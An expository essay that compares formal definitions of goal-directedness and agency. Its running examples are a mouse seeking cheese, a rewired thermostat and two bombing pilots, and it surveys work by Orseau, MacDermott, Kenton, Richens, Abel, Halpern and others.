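In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that the intentional stance is justified only when a system pursues its goal in a variety of ways. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just these cases, but a desire for food explains them all. A thermostat only closes a switch when the room is cold, so attributing a desire for warmth to it adds nothing to the mechanical explanation. By this standard, the corridor provides weak evidence that the mouse wants the cheese, because the mouse has only one way of getting it. The evidence would be stronger if the mouse also dug, climbed and swam to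 reach the cheese.

### Agents and devices

Dennett's test compares explanations, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that goes straight from what the system has sensed and done to the probabilities of its next action. They describe an "agent" by a utility function, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that function and slips with some probability ε. An observer who starts out undecided between the two gets

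P(agent given behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, gave to the observed actions, and D is the same for the device descriptions.

The averages need weights, and in the general theory these favour simplicity. A device whose shortest description takes ℓ bits has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, and goals can be weighted in the same way. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight, so the very long utility function made to fit the twitching robot starts with very little.

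Favouring simpler descriptions also creates a problem. A device's program may contain a planner and a goal, so describing a true agent as a device adds only the fixed length of the planner. The agent description's advantage can never exceed that length, however much behaviour the observer sees. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the agent description is not penalised for planning time, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complex goals to compensate. Whether a system counts as an agent thus depends partly on how the observer weighs length against computing time.

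The tests use a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react to whatever is in front of them and to their own last move. Each agent has one of the four balloons as its goal. All four goals have equal weight, so the preference for simple goals does not affect the results. The table scores each explanation by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves, so a lower score is better.

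| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes balloons halfway | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

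The difference of 6.85 for the direct route means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's, because something moving without a goal is unlikely to end up in a place that is hard to reach. For the triangle that changes balloons, the observer has to allow for a change of goal, or the agent explanation's score rises to 92.1 and the device explanation, with a lower score, becomes the better one. Guessing each of the 100 random moves would score 138.6, which is lower than either explanation's score, so the 92% probability of a device in that case doesn't mean that the device description is good.

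To apply the same formulas to the mouse, suppose it makes ten runs, five with the cheese on each side, and goes to the cheese in four of the five runs on each side. The agent description covers both sides with one goal, getting the cheese, while the device description needs one rule for a smell on the left and another for a smell on the right. The agent description gives the observed runs a probability of 1/495 and the device description gives them 1/900, so the probability that the mouse is an agent is about 65%. After a hundred runs in the same proportions, that probability is still only 84%. If we allow the device the single rule "turn towards the smell", both descriptions give the runs the same probability.

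A system can pass this test without planning. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which can choose strong moves by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A description of the network as a device would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the goal of winning at Go can be stated in a few words. The intentional stance therefore suits the network, although it might fail the mechanistic version of the account, which requires the system to predict outcomes.

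### Scoring the mouse

The earlier method picks out the better of two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how strongly the behaviour supports a goal. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better an observer can predict the system's actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

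The observer first needs to know what a mouse with this goal would do. It would be a mistake to assume that it always goes to the cheese, because a single error would then refute the hypothesis. So the observer considers every level of competence, from perfect success to perfect failure, and for each level takes the most random behaviour that achieves it. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name, and choosing the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, these model mice go towards the cheese with probability

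P(towards) = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>)

The number β represents the model mouse's competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β increases it goes to the cheese more reliably.

The observer then picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. The probability is 0.8 when e<sup>2β</sup> = 4, which gives β = log 2, or about 0.69. The accuracy of the prediction is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

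0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

No other β gives a higher accuracy. At β = 1, for example, the model mouse succeeds 88% of the time, and the accuracy falls to −0.53 because the model assigns too little probability to the real mouse's errors. Random guessing has an accuracy of log ½ = −0.69. The score is the best accuracy minus that of random guessing, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, β is infinite and the prediction is perfect, so the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time scores 0.

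MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the measure:

- The score doesn't change if we multiply all the utilities by the same non-zero number or add a constant to them. This is as it should be, because the zero point and unit are arbitrary. If getting the cheese is worth +2 and missing it −2, the best β is simply half as large.
- The score is never below 0, which is what random behaviour gets. It is never above the sum, over all the system's decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only best policy for the goal.
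- The score is 0 for any goal that the system's actions can't affect.

The first property also holds for negative numbers. Multiplying the utilities by −1 turns the goal of getting the cheese into the goal of avoiding it, so, oddly, a mouse that avoids the cheese eight times in ten also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and that consistent failure is as unlikely as consistent success. They add that anyone who objects can make the score negative for a system that does worse than chance.

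The second property shows that the score measures the amount of evidence, not the strength of desire. Scores add up over separate decisions, so ten runs by the 80% mouse total 1.93, while one run by the perfect mouse scores 0.69. This doesn't mean that the first mouse wants cheese almost three times as much.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer who doesn't know the goal can calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three candidates: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. The result depends on which class the observer allows. If utility may depend on the system's own movements, any behaviour without randomness gets the maximum score, including the twitching robot's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring systems on what their actions bring about. For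 the same reason, they think scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little.

The measure can't distinguish final goals, which the mouse seeks for their own sake, from instrumental ones. Suppose the mouse wants the cheese only in order to be full, and its movements affect its hunger only through the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score for the cheese must then be at least as high as the score for being full. If the cheese fills the mouse nine times in ten, both scores are 0.19, because a slightly higher β makes up for the uncertainty. One advantage is that an observer can find signs of a goal without following an action's consequences into the distant future.

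MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points in the top right. It loses 10 points on the cliff squares along the top row and 1 point anywhere else, and wind sometimes blows it a square closer to the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 for the goal of earning these points. When the agent strayed from that policy 10% of the time, the score fell to 2.4, and at 50% it was 0.2. The score probably drops so steeply because, under the model, mistakes are rarer when they lose more points, whereas these agents were as likely to stray beside the cliff as anywhere else. Using a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent gave scores of 26.1 for the policy that strayed 10% of the time and 2.9 for the one that strayed 50% of the time.

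In a second experiment, the goal grew from one square to two, three and then four, which made it easier to reach. The best policies for these versions scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively. The scores mostly fell because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to achieve it. The utility functions found by the neural network scored between 32 and 35 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal for which its policy was optimal. On this measure, the best-supported goal can be more specific than the one the system was built to pursue. The network's search can also miss the best utility function, as it did for the one-square goal, where it found one that scored 34.3, compared with 37.8 for the actual goal.

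To calculate a score, the observer needs to know both how the system behaved and what other policies would have led to. Working this out may take too much computation in a complicated environment. The score also depends on the situations the system happens to meet. For example, two mice might behave alike everywhere except at the entrance to a maze, where one turns into a part with many choices and the other into a part with few. Their scores could then be very different.

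### No cheese, finer goals and two mice

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure can be objective. Several of its objections change the mouse's maze. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well at getting cheese as any mouse could. In another, a stone replaces the mouse, and in a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case random behaviour is also optimal, which might seem to make anything goal-directed towards whatever it can't influence.

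The measure already correctly gives 0 in these cases. The missing cheese and the stone fall under the third property, and the black hole also scores 0 as long as the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the score is 0 when there is no cheese, but reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. The behaviours are indeed equal, but this is not a problem for the measure, because they are equal only in that none of them is evidence of the goal.

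The empty maze does reveal a problem with the measure, though. Suppose the mouse has always found cheese at the end of the left passage, but somebody has removed it. The mouse runs down the left passage and sniffs around. It is surely looking for cheese, but its score for getting cheese is 0 because the measure uses the actual consequences of each movement, not the ones the mouse expects. To attribute this goal to the mouse, an observer has to add the mouse's beliefs to the model.

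Another objection is that a goal can always be described more or less finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or anything yellow, and in the corridor all these descriptions get the same score. An observer can separate some of them by changing the set-up. With cheese at one end and a yellow sponge at the other, the goal of reaching something yellow scores 0 because the mouse achieves it either way, while a mouse that picks the cheese eight times in ten scores 0.19 for cheese. This only partly answers the objection, because there will always be finer descriptions that nobody has tested, and, as CliffWorld showed, the measure tends to give narrow descriptions higher scores.

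The measure cannot handle two mice that can both smell the cheese and each decide where to go based on what they see the other do, because it needs a causal diagram without loops. We could break the encounter into short steps, so that each mouse responds only to what the other has just done. Even then, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

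Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the system will help either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to the many ways a network can realise the same goal. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sort points into groups, and a failure to read their raw numbers doesn't show that better methods would fail on a system that plans. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study goal-directed behaviour by simulating many agents together, without assuming that a goal inside each agent causes what it does.

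### A cheese-seeker and a mistaken cheese-avoider

The mouse in the empty maze needed beliefs as well as a goal, and behaviour alone can't determine both. For example, two mice in the original corridor could both go towards the smell while having opposite goals. One wants the cheese and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is on the side the smell comes from. The other wants to avoid the cheese and wrongly thinks there is a 90% chance that it is on the opposite side.

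| | Cheese-seeker | Mistaken cheese-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Value of getting the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Value of missing the cheese | 0 | 1 |
| Believed chance that the cheese is on the side of the smell | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Expected value of going towards the smell | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected value of going the other way | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The expected values are identical, so the two mice will behave in the same way, including any errors they make. We could tell them apart if we knew what either of them believed. Similarly, if we know an agent's goal, we can use its behaviour to infer its beliefs. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and is known to want to cure the patient. An experimenter varies the probability that the patient has the first of two conditions and notes where the agent switches treatments. If each treatment works on only one condition and the agent switches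 when the probability of the first condition is 30%, it must think that the first treatment is 7/3 times as likely to work on its own condition as the second is. But Levine notes that if we know neither the goal nor the beliefs, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

Someone who believes the mouse is an avoider can explain why it keeps ending up with the cheese by saying that it never learns from its mistake. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that such an explanation is always available. The paper divides a person or animal into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's or animal's biases and false beliefs. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.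 The proof is trivial, because a planner may ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. More observation doesn't help, since the result holds even if we already know what the mouse would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule out such contrived planners by favouring simpler explanations. We can reverse any planner and its reward together without changing the behaviour. A mouse that wants cheese and chooses the best way to get it behaves exactly like a mouse that hates cheese and always chooses the worst way to avoid it. The second description is longer only by the instruction to reverse both. Some of the simplest explanations are even less sensible, such as that the mouse has no preferences and just behaves like this, or that it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does, as in Shah's example of the twitching robot. Both are hardly longer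 than a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that.

A realistic account of a person is likely to be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To find out what these people really wanted, we would have to decide how much of each price was due to the irrelevant number, and we can't work that out from the prices alone. Yet people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observing behaviour, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions.

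Both formal measures make assumptions of this kind. The agents in *Agents and Devices* mostly take the best action for their goal, and in the experiments they know the layout of the grid. Maximum entropy goal-directedness in effect assumes that the mouse's beliefs are correct, which excludes the mistaken avoider. But it allows a negative β, which describes a mouse that systematically takes the worst action for its goal, so it gives liking cheese and disliking cheese the same score.

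It seems reasonable to assume that the mouse is roughly competent, because a mouse that got everything backwards would not live long, and its ancestors would not have either. But this reasoning relies on how mice evolved, which we can't infer from the runs in the corridor. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and if the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new situations. Real mice do not maximise utility or generalise perfectly.

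### Whether the mouse has the goal

Dennett contrasts two views of belief that also apply to goals. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus. It is an objective fact about what is inside someone, and an observer can only make an educated guess at it. On the other view, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard firmly take the second view of goals and say that a score measures only how well a model fits a system.

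That seems right about the score, but the score depends less on the beholder than their title suggests. Two observers who agree on the maze, the outcomes that matter and the candidate goal will both get 0.19. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which relies on the measure in an argument about AI systems, makes a similar point, that the measure still involves interpretation but makes it explicit and relative to candidate objectives. The interpretation lies in choosing the candidates and assuming competence, both of which other people can examine and dispute.

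On the behavioural version of the account, the mouse has, to some degree, the goal of getting the cheese, compared with the alternatives the observer has considered. The corridor alone supports only a weak form of this claim. It is easy to predict better than random guessing, and the rule "turn towards the smell, four times in five" has the same accuracy as the goal, −0.50. The goal becomes the better explanation when the mouse finds cheese by many routes that no single short rule would cover.

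Even a high score in a hundred mazes would not show whether the other two versions hold. The utilities and the β belong to the observer's model, and there may be nothing like them in the mouse. A contributor to *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, an online discussion of Dennett's view, suggests that whether a model predicts behaviour and whether it describes what is in the mouse become harder to separate if we demand predictions about new situations, since the models that generalise best will tend to resemble what produces the behaviour. This is plausible, but two different mechanisms can still produce the same behaviour in every situation anyone tries. The score also does not measure whether the goal is good for the mouse, as the own-good version requires, so a mouse that runs just as reliably to poisoned cheese gets the same score.

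## A thermostat wired to the wrong machine: testing whether a system would adapt

A heating thermostat switches on a heater when the room falls below a set temperature, say 20°C, and switches it off once the room is warm. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead. When the room cools to 19°C, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat never switches it off. Before the swap, an observer could predict the thermostat's behaviour very well by assuming it aimed at 20°C. After the swap, that assumption gives the wrong prediction, because a system aiming at 20°C would switch the air conditioner off.

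### Systems that would act differently

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, even if it is exactly the right size for reducing the flow of water, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

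This partly explains what it means to say that an agent acts *because* it expects its action to raise value. If that is why it acts, it should act differently once it learns that the action's effect on value has changed. The twitching robot fails this test because it would play back the same list of twitches whatever they caused.

Kenton and colleagues think their definition improves on Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. When a system makes only one choice between left and right, its behaviour is so simple that describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter. A comparison based only on what a system actually does may also count a rock as an agent.

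### The test on a small graph

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Getting it is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. The causal graph is a simple chain:

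choice → position → cheese

Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule for how it depends on the variable before it. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the one for the choice is the mouse's policy. An experimenter changes one of the other mechanisms, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too.

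| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Expected value of going right | Expected value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the first row, for example, going right is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The last two rows are the most informative. The ice there is so slippery that the mouse does best by setting off away from the cheese, so a mouse with the fixed rule "turn towards the smell" would get both wrong.

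A change of policy shows that the mouse is responding to the effects of its choice, but it doesn't show which effect the mouse wants. To find out, the experimenter can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it wanted to be on the right only to get the cheese. Position was an instrumental goal, and cheese is the final goal among the variables in this graph. Maximum entropy goal-directedness could not distinguish the instrumental goal from the final one.

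The experimenter can also put the mouse on one side or the other regardless of its choice. A mouse that still changes its policy when the cheese moves can't be doing so to get the cheese, because its choice no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. This second check excludes systems that change their policy for some unrelated reason.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every final goal under certain assumptions. The assumptions include that agents respond optimally to every change and always break ties the same way, and that the experimenter can impose any relationship between the variables. Real mice and laboratories meet these conditions only roughly.

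The system must also be able to learn of the change. Someone who doesn't know that her heater is now an air conditioner will probably turn it up when she feels cold, just as the thermostat does. She still counts as an agent because she would soon notice, or because we could tell her. Whether a system counts as an agent under this test therefore depends partly on how much time and information the experimenter gives it.

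### Whose goal is 20°C?

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But if its designers had known it would control a cooling machine, they would probably have designed it differently. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so Kenton and colleagues count the combination as an agent. They take a similar view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is usually fixed once training ends, so it won't respond if its actions start to have different effects, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

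On this view, 20°C looks like the goal of the engineer, or of the householder who set the dial, and the thermostat is a means to it. The people would rewire the device to keep the room at 20°C, but the device would not rewire itself. Treating the engineer and the thermostat as one agent can give the thermostat too much credit. A hammer and its maker would also pass the test together, because the maker would have made a different hammer for a different kind of nail, even though only the maker adapts.

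The engineer could transfer some of this work to the device by adding a circuit that reverses the signal whenever the room keeps moving away from the set temperature. The improved thermostat would cope with the air conditioner on its own, and by this definition it would be an agent with respect to that change. It would still fail if somebody put its sensor in a refrigerator. People would still have chosen the temperature, but the test shows who or what adapts in pursuit of a goal, not who chose the goal or whom it benefits.

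The process outside the device can matter a great deal in practice. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends online content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. An earlier analysis judged this design safe because the predictions rest on a model of users' initial opinions, so the system would have no incentive to change them. But if the developers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the data, then the model, and then the recommendations. The system as a whole would be adapting to how its recommendations affect people, which is the sign of goal-directed influence under this definition.

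### Recovering a causal model from behaviour

The engineer can rewire the thermostat because she knows what heaters and air conditioners do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that successful adaptation requires such knowledge, in the sense that one can recover it from behaviour. Their theorem concerns regret, the difference between the highest expected utility a system could have achieved and what it does achieve. If a system keeps its regret low across a large set of interventions on its surroundings, its policy determines an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The model covers everything that influences the system's utility, and shows which variables affect which and with what probabilities. It is exact when regret is zero, and its errors grow in proportion to regret when regret is small.

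The proof uses switching points, like the one that revealed how well Levine's agent thought its two treatments worked. In a simplified version of the proof, Richens and Everitt add a second hidden variable, which shows how switching points can also reveal causes.

Suppose one treatment always cures condition A and the other always cures condition B, and neither does anything else. Every patient has one of the two conditions, and a cure is worth 1. We want to know whether the agent treats a certain infection as a cause of A. In a simulated clinic, an experimenter infects the patient with probability α and lets the illness develop, and otherwise gives the patient condition B directly. The agent knows α but doesn't see which of these happened. If an infected patient develops A with probability r, the expected values are

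EV(treatment for A) = αr

EV(treatment for B) = α(1 − r) + (1 − α) = 1 − αr

These are equal when r = 1/(2α). If the agent switches treatments at α = 0.625, it is acting as if r = 0.8.

The experimenter then does the reverse, clearing any infection with probability α and otherwise giving the patient condition A. If an uninfected patient develops A with probability s, the switch comes where s = 1 − 1/(2α). A switch at α = 2/3 gives s = 0.25, so the agent is acting as if infection raises the chance of A from 25% to 80%. If it took the infection to be only a symptom of A, it would expect adding or removing the infection to make no difference to A, and r and s would be equal.

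The theorem requires that we know the agent's utility function and that the agent knows which intervention is in force. It has exceptions for some finely balanced environments, and when regret is above zero, weak causal links may not show up. The agent's decision also must not change any variable that feeds into its utility. This condition excludes the thermostat, whose job is to change the room's temperature, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

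### Goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a companion result for systems that do change their surroundings. The result applies to a system that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of smaller goals, in an environment it can fully observe.

For example, a controller has a button that lights a boiler 70% of the time. It must commit at the start to one of two ways of achieving its goal. Either the boiler lights at most 6 times in ten presses (35% probability), or it lights more than 6 times (65%). A good controller commits to the second. If the threshold is 7 instead of 6, the first has a probability of 62%, so the controller commits to that instead. An experimenter who has never seen the boiler can infer from this change alone that the button lights it between about 65% and 74% of the time.

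Longer goals narrow the range. Suppose a system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, on every goal with up to n steps. If an outcome has probability p, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When an outcome has a 50% chance and a system does half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate of that chance is off by at most 0.1. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, it is off by at most 0.01. So even a system that often fails must have learned its environment accurately if it does this well on very long goals.

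Richens and colleagues prove that no such result holds for goals that concern only the next moment. A system can be perfect at these goals without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the action most likely to work.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

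Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with one to do well on average, and allows policies that choose at random. When the system can't observe everything, good performance requires a memory that separates histories with different implications for the future. Nayebi also shows that behaviour doesn't reveal everything. For example, we might learn from it that each of two treatments cures half of all patients, but not whether they cure the same half. A system also need not distinguish between situations that its tasks never require it to tell apart.

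### What the theorems leave open about the inside

The mechanistic version of the account requires, among other things, that an agent predict outcomes internally, and these theorems don't show that every capable agent does. Richens and colleagues establish only that the policy encodes a model. They make no claims about whether the system uses the model to plan or what it knows. Levine likewise notes that the earlier theorem doesn't show how the model is represented inside the agent, or whether it is represented there at all.

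An engineer could write down the best action for every intervention, observation and goal in an enormous table. A machine that looked up its actions in this table would have no regret, and we could extract a perfect causal model from what it does. But it would not predict anything when it acted, because the engineer would have done all the predicting when she filled in the table.

The machine must contain the information somewhere, because its contents produce its behaviour, but the information need not take the form of predictions. No real system can store a table of this size, so a system that adapts to a great many changes probably works out some consequences for itself. That inference is reasonable, but it isn't part of either proof.

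### Four choices behind every verdict

The results of the rewiring test depend on which variables the investigator puts in the graph, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a blueprint determines how a manufacturer builds a thermometer, and how the thermometer is built determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the test identifies the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. It identifies the thermometer as the decision if the investigator leaves out the blueprint, and as the goal if the investigator leaves out the readings instead.

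In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that all judgements about agency are relative in this way. They adapt four conditions from a biological account of agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a further choice, and the four choices together form a reference frame. For the thermostat, the choices might be as follows.

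| Choice | The thermostat qualifies if | It doesn't qualify if |
|---|---|---|
| Where the boundary is | The system includes the engineer | The system is the device alone |
| What counts as the source of action | The graph begins with the thermostat's signal | The graph traces the signal back to the design |
| Which goals to admit | Any goal that fits its past behaviour will do | The goal must also predict what it does after rewiring |
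| What counts as adaptation | Switching on and off with the temperature is enough | The switching rule itself must change |

The third choice can make the idea of agency empty, as the twitching robot showed. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, find the same problem in the causal definition. They call something an agent if it responds rationally to some utility function, whatever the mechanisms around it. An observer can therefore count anything as an agent by giving it a constant utility function, which values every outcome equally. They note that this description avoids false predictions only because it makes no real ones.

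Their remedy is to call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently under at least two settings of the surrounding mechanisms. The rock and the twitching robot fail this condition, but something whose behaviour changes by accident can meet it and still have constant utility. Suppose the thermostat's switch sticks more often when it carries the air conditioner's heavier current. Its behaviour now depends on the wiring, yet an observer could still say that it is indifferent to everything. The second check on the mouse deals with this case. If the switch keeps sticking even when its signal has no effect on the room, it isn't sticking for the sake of the temperature.

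### Relative but real

Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary. They offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and don't settle how to choose a frame. If the choices were arbitrary, agency might seem to exist only in the observer's mind.

That doesn't follow from relativity alone. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, investigators who make the same four choices will get the same answer from the rewiring experiment, as observers with the same assumptions did when they scored the mouse. The comparison is imperfect because the study of agency has nothing as general as physics' exact rules for converting speeds between frames.

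Some of the apparent disagreement about agency is about which system is being described. Someone who says that the engineer and thermostat together are an agent is talking about a different system from someone who says that the thermostat alone is not. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone. But the disagreement about adaptation can be resolved in a similar way. Both sides can accept that the thermostat's output changes with the temperature and that its rule doesn't change with the wiring. They differ only over whether "adaptation" should mean a change in the output or a change in the rule.

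What we count as part of the system also depends on what we want to know. If we are about to connect the thermostat to a new machine, we should draw the boundary around the device alone, because the engineers won't be there to help. We should include the engineers if we want to predict what next year's thermostats will be like.

There are also limits on how we may move between frames. A common design in reinforcement learning has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims to maximise reward. Kenton and colleagues describe this system both as two agents and, in less detail, as one agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues justify the second description on the grounds that the simpler causal model faithfully represents the detailed one,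 which it would not do if it got the effects of interventions wrong. For the same reason, an observer may treat the thermostat alone as an agent aiming at 20°C while the heater is connected, but using that description to predict the room's temperature after the swap will give the wrong answer.

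## A pilot bombing a factory: which expected effects are intended

Two pilots are deciding whether to fly a bombing raid. The factory pilot wants to destroy a weapons factory and knows that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The terror pilot wants to make the enemy surrender and plans to do it by killing the people of a town. Most of us would say that only the terror pilot intends the deaths, although both pilots are equally certain of them.

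Suppose that destroying the factory is worth +10 to the factory pilot, the deaths −2 and the flight −1. Bombing is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7, and staying home is worth 0. The totals are the same for the terror pilot if a surrender is worth +10 and the other values are unchanged. These totals explain why each pilot flies, but we can't work out which effects each is aiming at from the totals or from the values of the separate effects. The deaths are worth −2 to both pilots, but only the terror pilot aims at them, so we can't say that an agent aims at whatever it values and merely foresees the rest.

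The pilots differ in how they think the effects are connected:

Factory pilot: bombing → factory destroyed, and separately bombing → deaths

Terror pilot: bombing → deaths → surrender

An account of intention therefore needs to include the agent's beliefs about causes, as well as its values and probabilities. The distinction between intended and merely expected effects matters in ethics because of the doctrine of double effect, which allows an action with bad effects only if the good effects outweigh the bad ones, and the agent intends the good ones and does not intend the bad ones as either an end or a means.

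### Guaranteeing an effect

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention by asking which action would be best for the agent if an effect were going to happen anyway. If some other action would then be at least as good as the one the agent took, the effect was the agent's reason for acting. The experimenter who handed out cheese wherever the mouse went used a similar idea.

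| Pilot | Effect guaranteed | Value of staying home | Value of bombing | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory pilot | Factory destroyed | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Factory pilot | Deaths | −2 | 7 | No |
| Terror pilot | Surrender | 10 | 7 | Yes |
| Terror pilot | Deaths | 8 | 7 | Yes |

In the last row, the deaths bring about the surrender even if the pilot stays home, so he gets 10 − 2 = 8 without flying. He intends the deaths as a means, even though he would rather they were unnecessary.

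The formal definition concerns sets of variables, such as whether the factory is standing. Let a be the action and O a set of variables. The condition is

EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O as a would have left it)

EU is expected utility, averaged over every causal model and set of circumstances that the agent considers possible. The maximum is over a reference set of alternative actions a′. If the condition holds for O and for no smaller part of O, the agent intends to affect every variable in O. The requirement about smaller parts excludes side effects such as the deaths. Guaranteeing both the factory's destruction and the deaths would make staying home worth 8, more than 7, but guaranteeing the destruction alone is enough to meet the condition.

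The definition uses sets because an agent can have several reasons. Suppose the factory pilot will also receive a medal worth 5, which raises the value of bombing to 12. Guaranteeing the factory's destruction makes staying home worth only 10, and guaranteeing the medal makes it worth 5. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 15, which is more than bombing, so the pilot intends both. If the medal is worth only 2, bombing is worth 9, so guaranteeing the factory's destruction is again enough to make staying home better, and the medal is a welcome side effect. The dividing line is a medal worth 3, because the deaths and the flight together lower the value of bombing by 3. If the medal were worth more than 3, the pilot would fly for it even if the factory were already in ruins. This is a reasonable place for the line, though it is odd for an intention to appear so abruptly.

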